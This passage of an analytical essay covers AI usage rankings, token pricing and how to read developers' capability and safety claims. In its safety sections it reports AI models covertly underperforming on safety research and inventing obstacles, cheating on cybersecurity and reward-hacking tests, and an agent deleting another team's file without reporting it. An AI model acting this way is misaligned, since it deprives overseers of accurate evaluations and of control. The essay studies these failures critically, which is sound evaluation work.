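| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% |
| Late 2025 | OpenRouter | About 33% |
| March 2026 | OpenRouter, ten largest developers | 40% |
| Mid-June 2026 | OpenRouter, ten largest developers | 60% |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter, named models only | 69% |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% |
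| 22 August 2026 | Vercel | 62% |

Tunguz's figure is higher partly because it covers only models that OpenRouter names in its charts. More recent data show how much this matters. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, up from about 7 trillion in the same week a year earlier. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, which was 85% of the top nine's tokens but 53% of the total.

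DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to late October 2026, with 123 trillion tokens. A newer version of it ranked fourth, with 43 trillion, although it had been out for less than two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had 30 trillion and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 23 trillion. OpenRouter doesn't mark which models in its list have open weights.

By Vercel's count, 81% of the tokens in July 2026 went to models that had not been on its platform six months before. Open-weight models may have gained users because they had become better, so the reversal can't show whether buyers in 2025 used the earlier ones less than they deserved.

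### Tokens and money

A share of tokens can differ enormously from a share of spending. If open-weight models have a share t of tokens at an average price p_o, and proprietary models cost p_c, the open-weight share of spending is

t p_o / (t p_o + (1 − t) p_c)

At Nagle and Yue's prices of $0.23 and $1.86, a 20% share of tokens comes to 3% of spending:

0.2 × 0.23 / (0.2 × 0.23 + 0.8 × 1.86) ≈ 0.03

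(Their measured figure was 4%. The two average prices cover only prompt tokens, while their revenue figures include answers.)

At those prices, open-weight models with 69% of tokens would account for 22% of spending. They would need 89% of tokens to account for half.

These calculations assume that 2025 prices still held in 2026. The result changes noticeably if they didn't:

| Proprietary price, as a multiple of the open-weight price | Spending share at 20% of tokens | Spending share at 69% of tokens |
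|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 8.1 (2025 prices) | 3% | 22% |
| 6 | 4% | 27% |
| 3 | 8% | 43% |

Vercel's figures suggest that the difference in price per token between open-weight and other models can change within a month. In June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens and under 4% of spending, which implies that other models cost about ten times as much per token or more. In July, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, which implies that other models cost about six times as much. The change came from two new open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for which customers paid more than eleven times as much per token as for DeepSeek's models. Vercel values all requests at list prices, so discounts could change these figures, and it counts only four open-weight developers.

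Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) estimated each developer's share of tokens and spending over four weeks in March and April 2026. Grouping the developers by revenue model gives a clearer division than grouping them by license:

| Developers | Main source of money | Share of tokens | Estimated share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to proprietary models | 22.1% | 70.5% |
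| Google, Alibaba, Xiaomi | Other businesses | 39.0% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, StepFun | Mostly access to open-weight models | 26.6% | 8.6% |

Anthropic and OpenAI took in about six times as much per token as the companies with other large businesses, and ten times as much as the open-weight sellers. Google's models are mostly proprietary, but they cost an average of $1.12 per million tokens, compared with $1.47 for Xiaomi's. A company with advertising income can afford to charge little whether or not it releases weights.

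The table probably overstates what open-weight developers earn, because other hosts keep the money from the customers they serve. It also doesn't show how much a high rank is worth to each group, so we can't tell from it which group has the stronger incentive to seek one.

OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% on what customers spend, so it earns less on cheap tokens. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% from March to July 2026 while its token volume nearly tripled. Together, these estimates would mean that revenue grew by about a fifth. But Asplund also estimates that revenue grew by 29% a month over four months, or nearly threefold, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

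### How to buy a place in a usage ranking

A developer can increase usage of its model by giving it away. Dataconomy reports that free promotions in programming tools added to the token count of MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model. Developers of proprietary models do this too. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming requests because it had given away so much usage. Its mix of users also changed abruptly in November 2025, when some consumer apps began offering its model for free.

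OpenRouter's October figures show how quickly free traffic can disappear. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth for the week, with 12.6 trillion tokens, an average of 1.8 trillion a day. By the last day of that week, it had dropped out of the top ten, which means it processed fewer than 625 billion tokens that day. The paid version processed 678 billion, twice as many as the day before. The promotion may have won MiniMax some paying customers, but the free version had lost most of its traffic.

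Tenth place that week took 5.2 trillion tokens. At $0.30 per million, the average price of DeepSeek's models in Codesota's data, giving that many tokens away would cost about $1.6 million a week in lost sales. The computing itself would cost less if the price includes a profit. That is a small sum for a company the size of Google, Meta or Alibaba, but a large one for a startup that depends on API sales. Companies with other income may therefore find it easier to gain usage by giving tokens away, as well as to test many variants on Arena.

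The third most-used model of the month was "Space Bunny Alpha", whose developer OpenRouter identifies only as "stealth". Like a private variant on Arena, it lets the developer collect reactions before attaching its own name to the model, but the model's usage is public.

Default settings can have a similar effect to giveaways. If a popular programming tool comes with one model already selected, that model gets the tokens of everyone who never changes the setting. Some services also choose a model automatically for each request, often by price. Neither OpenRouter's rankings nor Vercel's reports separate these tokens from those of people who compared several models and picked one. A single large app could also move a model several places in the rankings by changing its supplier.

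Token counts also depend on the kind of work. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor on Vercel because people gave it long tasks with many steps. Most tokens on OpenRouter come from prompts. By late 2025, the average request had more than 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 output tokens, and programming requests often had over 20,000 prompt tokens. A model that reads a lot of code can therefore rank above one that answers many short questions.

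DeepSeek's lead over OpenAI on OpenRouter was much narrower when measured by requests instead of tokens. In the week of 19 October 2026, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests, OpenAI had 18.5% and Anthropic had 5.5%.

### Do customers switch?

If customers rarely reconsidered their choice of model, usage data would reflect habit more than quality. Nagle and Yue cite a 2025 study by Fradkin that used OpenRouter data to examine substitution between leading proprietary models. It also considered market expansion (a new model attracting new work) and "multihoming" (a customer using several models at once). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues have since extended this work to supply and demand in the wider market.

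A model can rise in the rankings without taking customers from other models. Kimi's total usage on Vercel more than quadrupled in July 2026, while usage of the older Kimi models fell only slightly. Vercel concludes that the demand was new. DeepSeek's growth looks more like substitution, at least in personal assistants, where its share of tokens more than tripled in a month while Google's fell by more than half.

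Vercel's customers can switch AI models by changing one line of code, and many switch often. Vercel looked at thousands of teams that had used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four moved at least a tenth of their usage to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Anthropic still received 65% of spending in July on 30% of tokens, at 4.4 times the average price of other developers' models.

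Teams that rearrange a quarter of their usage in a month must know about DeepSeek, which weakens the idea that buyers simply overlook cheaper models. In programming, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of Vercel's tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Most likely, customers give easy work to cheap models and pay more for work in which mistakes matter more. But customers who choose a gateway like Vercel's are the most interested in switching, and the figures are weak evidence about companies that have yearly contracts with one developer.

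Export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks. When it returned in July, Vercel found that its daily usage went back almost exactly to the earlier level, and that nine in ten of the teams using it were new to the model. Vercel takes this to mean that demand comes from the work and not from customer loyalty. But the high share of new teams could also reflect the platform's fast growth and the model's short time on the market before the suspension, which would have left few earlier users to win back.

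Business surveys and payment records cover some of the companies that don't use gateways:

- Ramp, which provides company payment cards, found that 6.1% of its customers that buy AI paid for a platform serving open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026)).
- Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, as summarized on the blog kcalhoon. That leaves 12% for everyone else, including all the Chinese developers.
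- Constellation Research notes that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June 2026. Open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens that month, so a fairly small number of heavy users probably accounted for much of the traffic.

All of these organizations have something to gain. Menlo Ventures has invested in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, which ranks first in Menlo's estimate. Nagle and Yue used an earlier Menlo estimate to calculate their $24.8 billion figure, and that estimate was partly based on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Asplund lists Vercel and Ramp among the companies that offer model routing, a service that is worth more if customers believe they should use several models. But the broad result doesn't depend on any one of these organizations. Menlo and Vercel have different interests and methods, and both rank Anthropic first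 by spending.

### Do the highest-scoring models get the most use?

Codesota compared models' benchmark ranks with their shares of OpenRouter's tokens and found the two "closer to anti-correlated", meaning higher-ranked models tended to be used less. It gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't separate open-weight from proprietary models.

A report by Mozilla allows a rough comparison of open-weight and proprietary models. According to NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all had open weights, so the most-used proprietary model was eighth at best. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, however, the proprietary Claude Opus 5 was first with 61 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, was fourth with 57.

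Price seems to explain much of this, because customers also favor cheaper models within each group. Kimi K3 had the highest index score of any open-weight model, but at the end of July it ranked eighth on Vercel by tokens. The much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first for the month. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest and cheapest of the GPT-5 family, accounted for 85% of the growth among OpenAI's models in July. Sometimes customers give up little measured ability by choosing the cheaper model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on the programming test DeepSWE, but the DeepSeek model processed about five times as many tokens on OpenRouter in October.

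Ranking models by spending brings the order closer to benchmark rankings. The two models that earned the most on Vercel in July were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both far more expensive than average. This is partly because an expensive model needs fewer tokens to reach the same revenue. The spending ranking is also consistent with Raman and colleagues' finding that models within 150 points of Arena's leader had 70% of OpenRouter's tokens, because that range is wide enough to include many cheap models. A fairer test would compare similarly priced models to see whether the higher-scoring ones get more use, with separate comparisons for open-weight and proprietary models. If scores predicted usage less well among open-weight models, that would suggest their benchmarks are less reliable.

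## Reading capability claims in safety assessments

Developers and governments also use test scores to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Here a high score can cost a developer money, because a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards. Readers of a safety assessment therefore have to consider whether a score is too low as well as whether it is too high.

### When a low score pays

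Several large developers have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applies thresholds for developing new biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

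Suppose each point of a published score is worth 1 to a developer, and a score of 50 or more triggers safeguards that cost 10. A developer whose model can score 55 gets 55 − 10 = 45 if it reports that result, but almost 50 if its tests come out just below the threshold. The developer therefore gains from a low score if the model's true score is between 50 and 60. Above 60, it gains more by reporting the full score and paying for the safeguards.

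The developer could understate the model's capability without falsifying anything. It could elicit the model poorly by giving it fewer attempts, a simpler agent program or less computing time. It could also test several versions and report the weakest, which is best-of-N selection in reverse. If many developers did this, their scores would bunch just under the threshold, but far too few assessments have been published to look for such a pattern.

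The size of this incentive depends partly on how a developer releases its models. A company that sells access can add filters and monitoring to its service and keep selling. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a threshold that requires safeguards may rule out the release. However, a delay hurts a company that depends on sales more than one with advertising income.

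### A result just under the line

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has twice reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models pose little risk from automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then changed the threshold before its next report, so comparing the two reports means comparing the wording of their thresholds as well as their results.

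According to the public version of the August report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite confidential version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

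METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

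These ranges are much too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The answer also depends on whether the figure counts only the acceleration due to AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, and the rest comes from things such as more staff and computing power.

Tuning to benchmarks could also affect the result. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The second explanation would fit the theory that companies with paying customers put less effort into rank alone, but OpenAI, one of those competitors, also has paying customers.

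Anthropic may have had good reasons for its public wording, since it thought its estimate was too high. But a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have used the same words. Readers can't tell from the phrase "not yet" which motive was behind it, and would have learned more from the estimate and its range.

### Too weak to be dangerous

A developer can argue that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Anthropic makes this argument in the part of its risk report on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The first of eight claims there is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims concern whether the models are misaligned and whether monitoring would catch them. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report,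 according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

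This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its reasoning implies that if a model is judged safe because it is weak, that conclusion may not hold for the next model. Anthropic lists related problems among its report's limitations, including that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

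Low scores also need checking because a model may perform below its ability. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing the work as either safety research or research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities research. An evaluator who saw only the safety version would have underestimated its ability by more than a third.

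The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop occurred alongside the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The experiment shows that a model can score below its ability without its developer intending it, but it doesn't show that Astra hides dangerous abilities.

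Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's behavior. Comparing matched tasks, as OpenAI did, is a useful second check because it can reveal a gap even when nothing in the reasoning looks suspicious.

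### Scores that cheating inflates

A score for a dangerous ability can also be too high. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1%.

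The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions not to cheat, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after receiving anti-cheating instructions. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results for individual models are less reliable than the averages.

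It isn't obvious whether a safety assessment should count these passes. A model that finds a solution online hasn't shown that it could work one out, but a criminal wouldn't care where the solution came from. Some of the models also probed the systems that ran the test, which takes some hacking skill. A developer close to a threshold has a reason to exclude these passes, while one advertising its model to security companies has a reason to include them. The safest course is to publish the results both with and without them.

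### Comparisons with other open-weight models

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in a programming environment.

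The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's proprietary o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "high" level of capability in both fields. It might have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially add to the capabilities people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. METR (2025) also tested the larger gpt-oss model and reviewed OpenAI's methods.

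The experiment was unusually demanding because OpenAI did some of the work a malicious user would have to do. This reduces the risk of underestimating the model. But later users may have better training methods and software than OpenAI had in 2025, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Comparing a new release only with existing models can also hide a gradual rise in capability, however good the tests are. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully claim to have added little, but after ten releases the best available model is 63% more capable than at the start. To prevent this, a developer would have to compare its model with a fixed level of danger as well as with the latest competitor, as OpenAI did by including o3.

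The comparison also gives a developer a reason to overrate its competitors, whereas in marketing it has a reason to underrate them. If an existing open-weight model scores 60 on a public test but would score only 50 on unseen questions, a new model that would score 60 on both appears to add nothing, even though it is 10 points better on unseen questions. If developers tune open-weight models to public benchmarks, the baseline for the comparison will be too high.

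Similar problems affect estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, which government tests and other studies mostly put at three to eight months. Governments can use this lag to prepare. If they expect eight months between the first proprietary model with a dangerous ability and an open-weight equivalent, and the true figure is four, they have half the time they planned for. Scores from the developers of open-weight models tend to make the lag look shorter, while weak elicitation can make it look longer if it lowers open-weight models' scores more than proprietary models' scores. Tests on release day also don't measure improvements that users later make to an open-weight model.

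### Is "too dangerous to release" an advertisement?

Critics sometimes dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful. OpenAI faced this criticism in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This is consistent with excessive caution, but also with marketing, since the warning brought OpenAI a lot of attention and did it little harm.

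Withholding a model is a weak signal of its quality. In Spence's theory, a signal is informative if it is easier for the better candidate to send. Withholding is harder for a company with a powerful model, because it gives up more sales than a company with a mediocre one. It is easier still for a company that doesn't depend on sales.

Outside tests are therefore more informative than a developer's decision to withhold a model. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in 2026, its claim that the model was unusually capable was open to the same suspicion. In the US government's tests, however, the model solved more of SWE-bench Verified and did better on the secret PortBench test than any other model in the comparison. These tests measure programming, not attacks, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic had made up the model's strength.

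The Astra case is more ambiguous. OpenAI announced its pause on 7 August 2026, and Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its web development ranking on 5 September. A company loses much less by delaying a model for a few weeks than by abandoning it, and this delay came with publicity about the model's abilities. But OpenAI might also have used those weeks to make the model safer, which is the purpose of thresholds.

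A warning about a model can be true even if it is also good advertising. Dismissing it carries a risk that buyers of ordinary products don't face, because if the warning is true, ignoring it harms people who never used the model.

| Claim | Likely bias if the developer makes it | More dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below a threshold | Ability too low | Ability too low, so safeguards come late |
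| The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe | Ability too low | Ability too low, especially in the next model |
| Open-weight models lag by a certain time | Too short from open-weight developers; too long from their competitors | Too long, so defenders have less time than they think |
| A release adds little risk | Existing models overrated, own model underrated | Added risk too low, since nobody can undo the release |
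| The model is too dangerous to release | Ability too high | Dismissing a warning that is true |

### Limiting AI by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

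Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

The measure is attractive for this purpose because it needs no human or AI judge, it changes smoothly as models improve, and any text written after a model's training can serve as a held-out test. Companies would still have to use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

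Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

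A developer might game perplexity if a low score worked against it. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer could average every prediction with an equal spread over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The right token's probability would fall to about 0.25 and the perplexity would rise to about 4. But the tokens would stay in the same order of likelihood, so a program that always picks the likeliest one would write the same text as before.

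An inspector with access to the model could probably detect such a crude trick, but weaker training on the kind of text used in the test would be harder to detect. The limits would apply to both companies, so each also has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to address through inspection, because a company could stay within the limit without cheating and still build a much more capable agent.

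### Rankings of safety

Developers want to place high in safety rankings, so they have the same incentive to overfit as with other rankings. A developer could train a model to behave well in the kinds of situations a test uses without improving its behavior elsewhere. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks.

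Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026, has 17 safety benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the tracker's test for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

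| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to proprietary models, took the first seven places. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though the bottom two were proprietary. These results fit the idea that companies with paying customers take more care over reliability. But xAI also sells access, and Google's three models in the table range from 8% to 63%, so differences within one company can be larger than those between companies.

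The percentages are averages over the 25 scenarios. A model could score 4%, close to Fable 5.2's score, by always cheating in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. A company planning to use an agent for one kind of work would need the results for each scenario.

Gray Swan also measures the chance that a person gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For biological weapons, this was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 77%.

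Real attempts aren't independent. In the company's November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, an average of about 1,260 each. 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. A few skilled or persistent attackers probably account for much of the total number of successes, and the average rate is a poor measure of what they can do.

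Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. It is based on sessions in which people give agents real work, and it covers failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims that a task is finished. Real sessions are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of scenarios. But agents that receive riskier work have more chances to fail, so comparisons between models have to account for differences in risk.

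Two changes to Arena's other agent scores show how much a score depends on its definition. Until 30 September, the steerability score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit, while one that made many had more chances to pass. The score now counts every turn Arena can judge. On 12 October, Arena replaced a score for recovering from failed computer commands with one for avoiding failures, which changed many models' positions. A developer that had trained its model to recover quickly would have raised the old score without making the model more reliable.

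*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a smaller comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. When asked later, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

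If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±2.4 points for the lowest rate and ±3.1 for the highest. The test can therefore distinguish the best model from the worst, but not the two Claude models from each other. Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's in this test and worse in Gray Swan's, possibly because the tasks differed or Gray Swan tested newer models.

The evaluators' funding differs too. Taxpayers fund the British institute. Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and it addresses its notices about the new scores to "the community and our customers". Gray Swan is a security startup, so the companies in its rankings are also potential customers. It publishes an independence policy but doesn't state on the tracker's front page who pays for the work.

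### Evaluators inside the companies

A public ranking can't cover everything that matters, since companies keep their strongest models and most of their safety data private. Some now let outside evaluators work inside the company, with varying limits on what they can see and publish.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it; it made no redactions |
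| METR's August–October study of AI research at Anthropic | About 15 interviews and internal data | METR could state its conclusions; Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, announced in October | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November | Within an agreed scope | Independent; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

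Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, confirms that the company can't veto their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

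An evaluator's right to publish its conclusions is less useful to readers if the evidence stays secret. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR itself was very uncertain.

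Redactions were a smaller problem in METR's pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried out earlier in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Cotra, who works with METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions, and it would be easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence.

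Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. People also move between AI companies and METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced leaving Anthropic for METR to put more pressure on the companies.

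METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. Donations from a developer's employees can create a less direct financial tie. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. Transluce received nothing from either company. It bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models, but losing the donations from Anthropic employees would still hurt the whole organization.

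Transluce designed its policy to meet a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this standard's employment rules overlook recent jobs and pending job offers, and that no such rule can stop evaluators from worrying about future access. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. That worry would bias reports towards low estimates of risk, which is also the direction of a developer's own bias near a threshold.

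METR's reports give some evidence against that worry, since METR criticized Anthropic's argument in May, October and November and received more access over that period. But outsiders could not easily tell if an evaluator had softened its criticism. The best protection is probably several evaluators with different funding, so that displeasing one company doesn't end the scrutiny.

### Reading a claim step by step

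A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model passed nearly 100% of Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, and described the test as "saturated". Kouremetis notes that Anthropic did not audit the passes for cheating.

1. **Which version earned the score?** Opus 4.6 is a model that customers could use, and the US government tested it separately. This avoids the problem with Llama 4, where the ranked model was not the one people could download. For a safety decision, a reader would also want to know whether Anthropic had a stronger model that it hadn't released.

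2. **How many variants did the developer test?** A developer might pick the best of many for marketing or the weakest for a safety test. Here it hardly matters, because a score near 100% leaves little room for a better variant, and picking the weakest would have lowered it.

3. **How much effort went into elicitation?** The number of attempts is especially important. If a task counts as passed after one success in 30 attempts, a model that succeeds only 15% of the time will pass it with a probability of 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99%. A customer who needs the right answer first time should discount such a score. A hacker who can keep trying should not.

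4. **Were the questions unseen?** No. The tasks come from past competitions and people have published solutions to them. Earlier audits found little cheating on Cybench, in 0.3% of one set of attempts and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. If the 37.1% from Kouremetis' audit applied to Opus 4.6, a score of 100% would drop to 63%, but that figure is an average over 22 models and may not fit this one.

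5. **How large is the margin of error?** Even a model that solved all 40 tasks might fail some others. If the tasks were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 93%. Cheating and repeated attempts could matter much more than this.

6. **Who paid for the test?** Anthropic tested its own model. Kouremetis published his audit through Dreadnode, a security company, which may gain business if people worry about what models do in such tests.

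7. **Which way does the incentive point?** A high score may attract security customers, but it also makes it harder to argue that the model needs no extra safeguards. Anthropic would have had little reason to exaggerate if it was mainly worried about a threshold, and rather more if it was thinking about sales.

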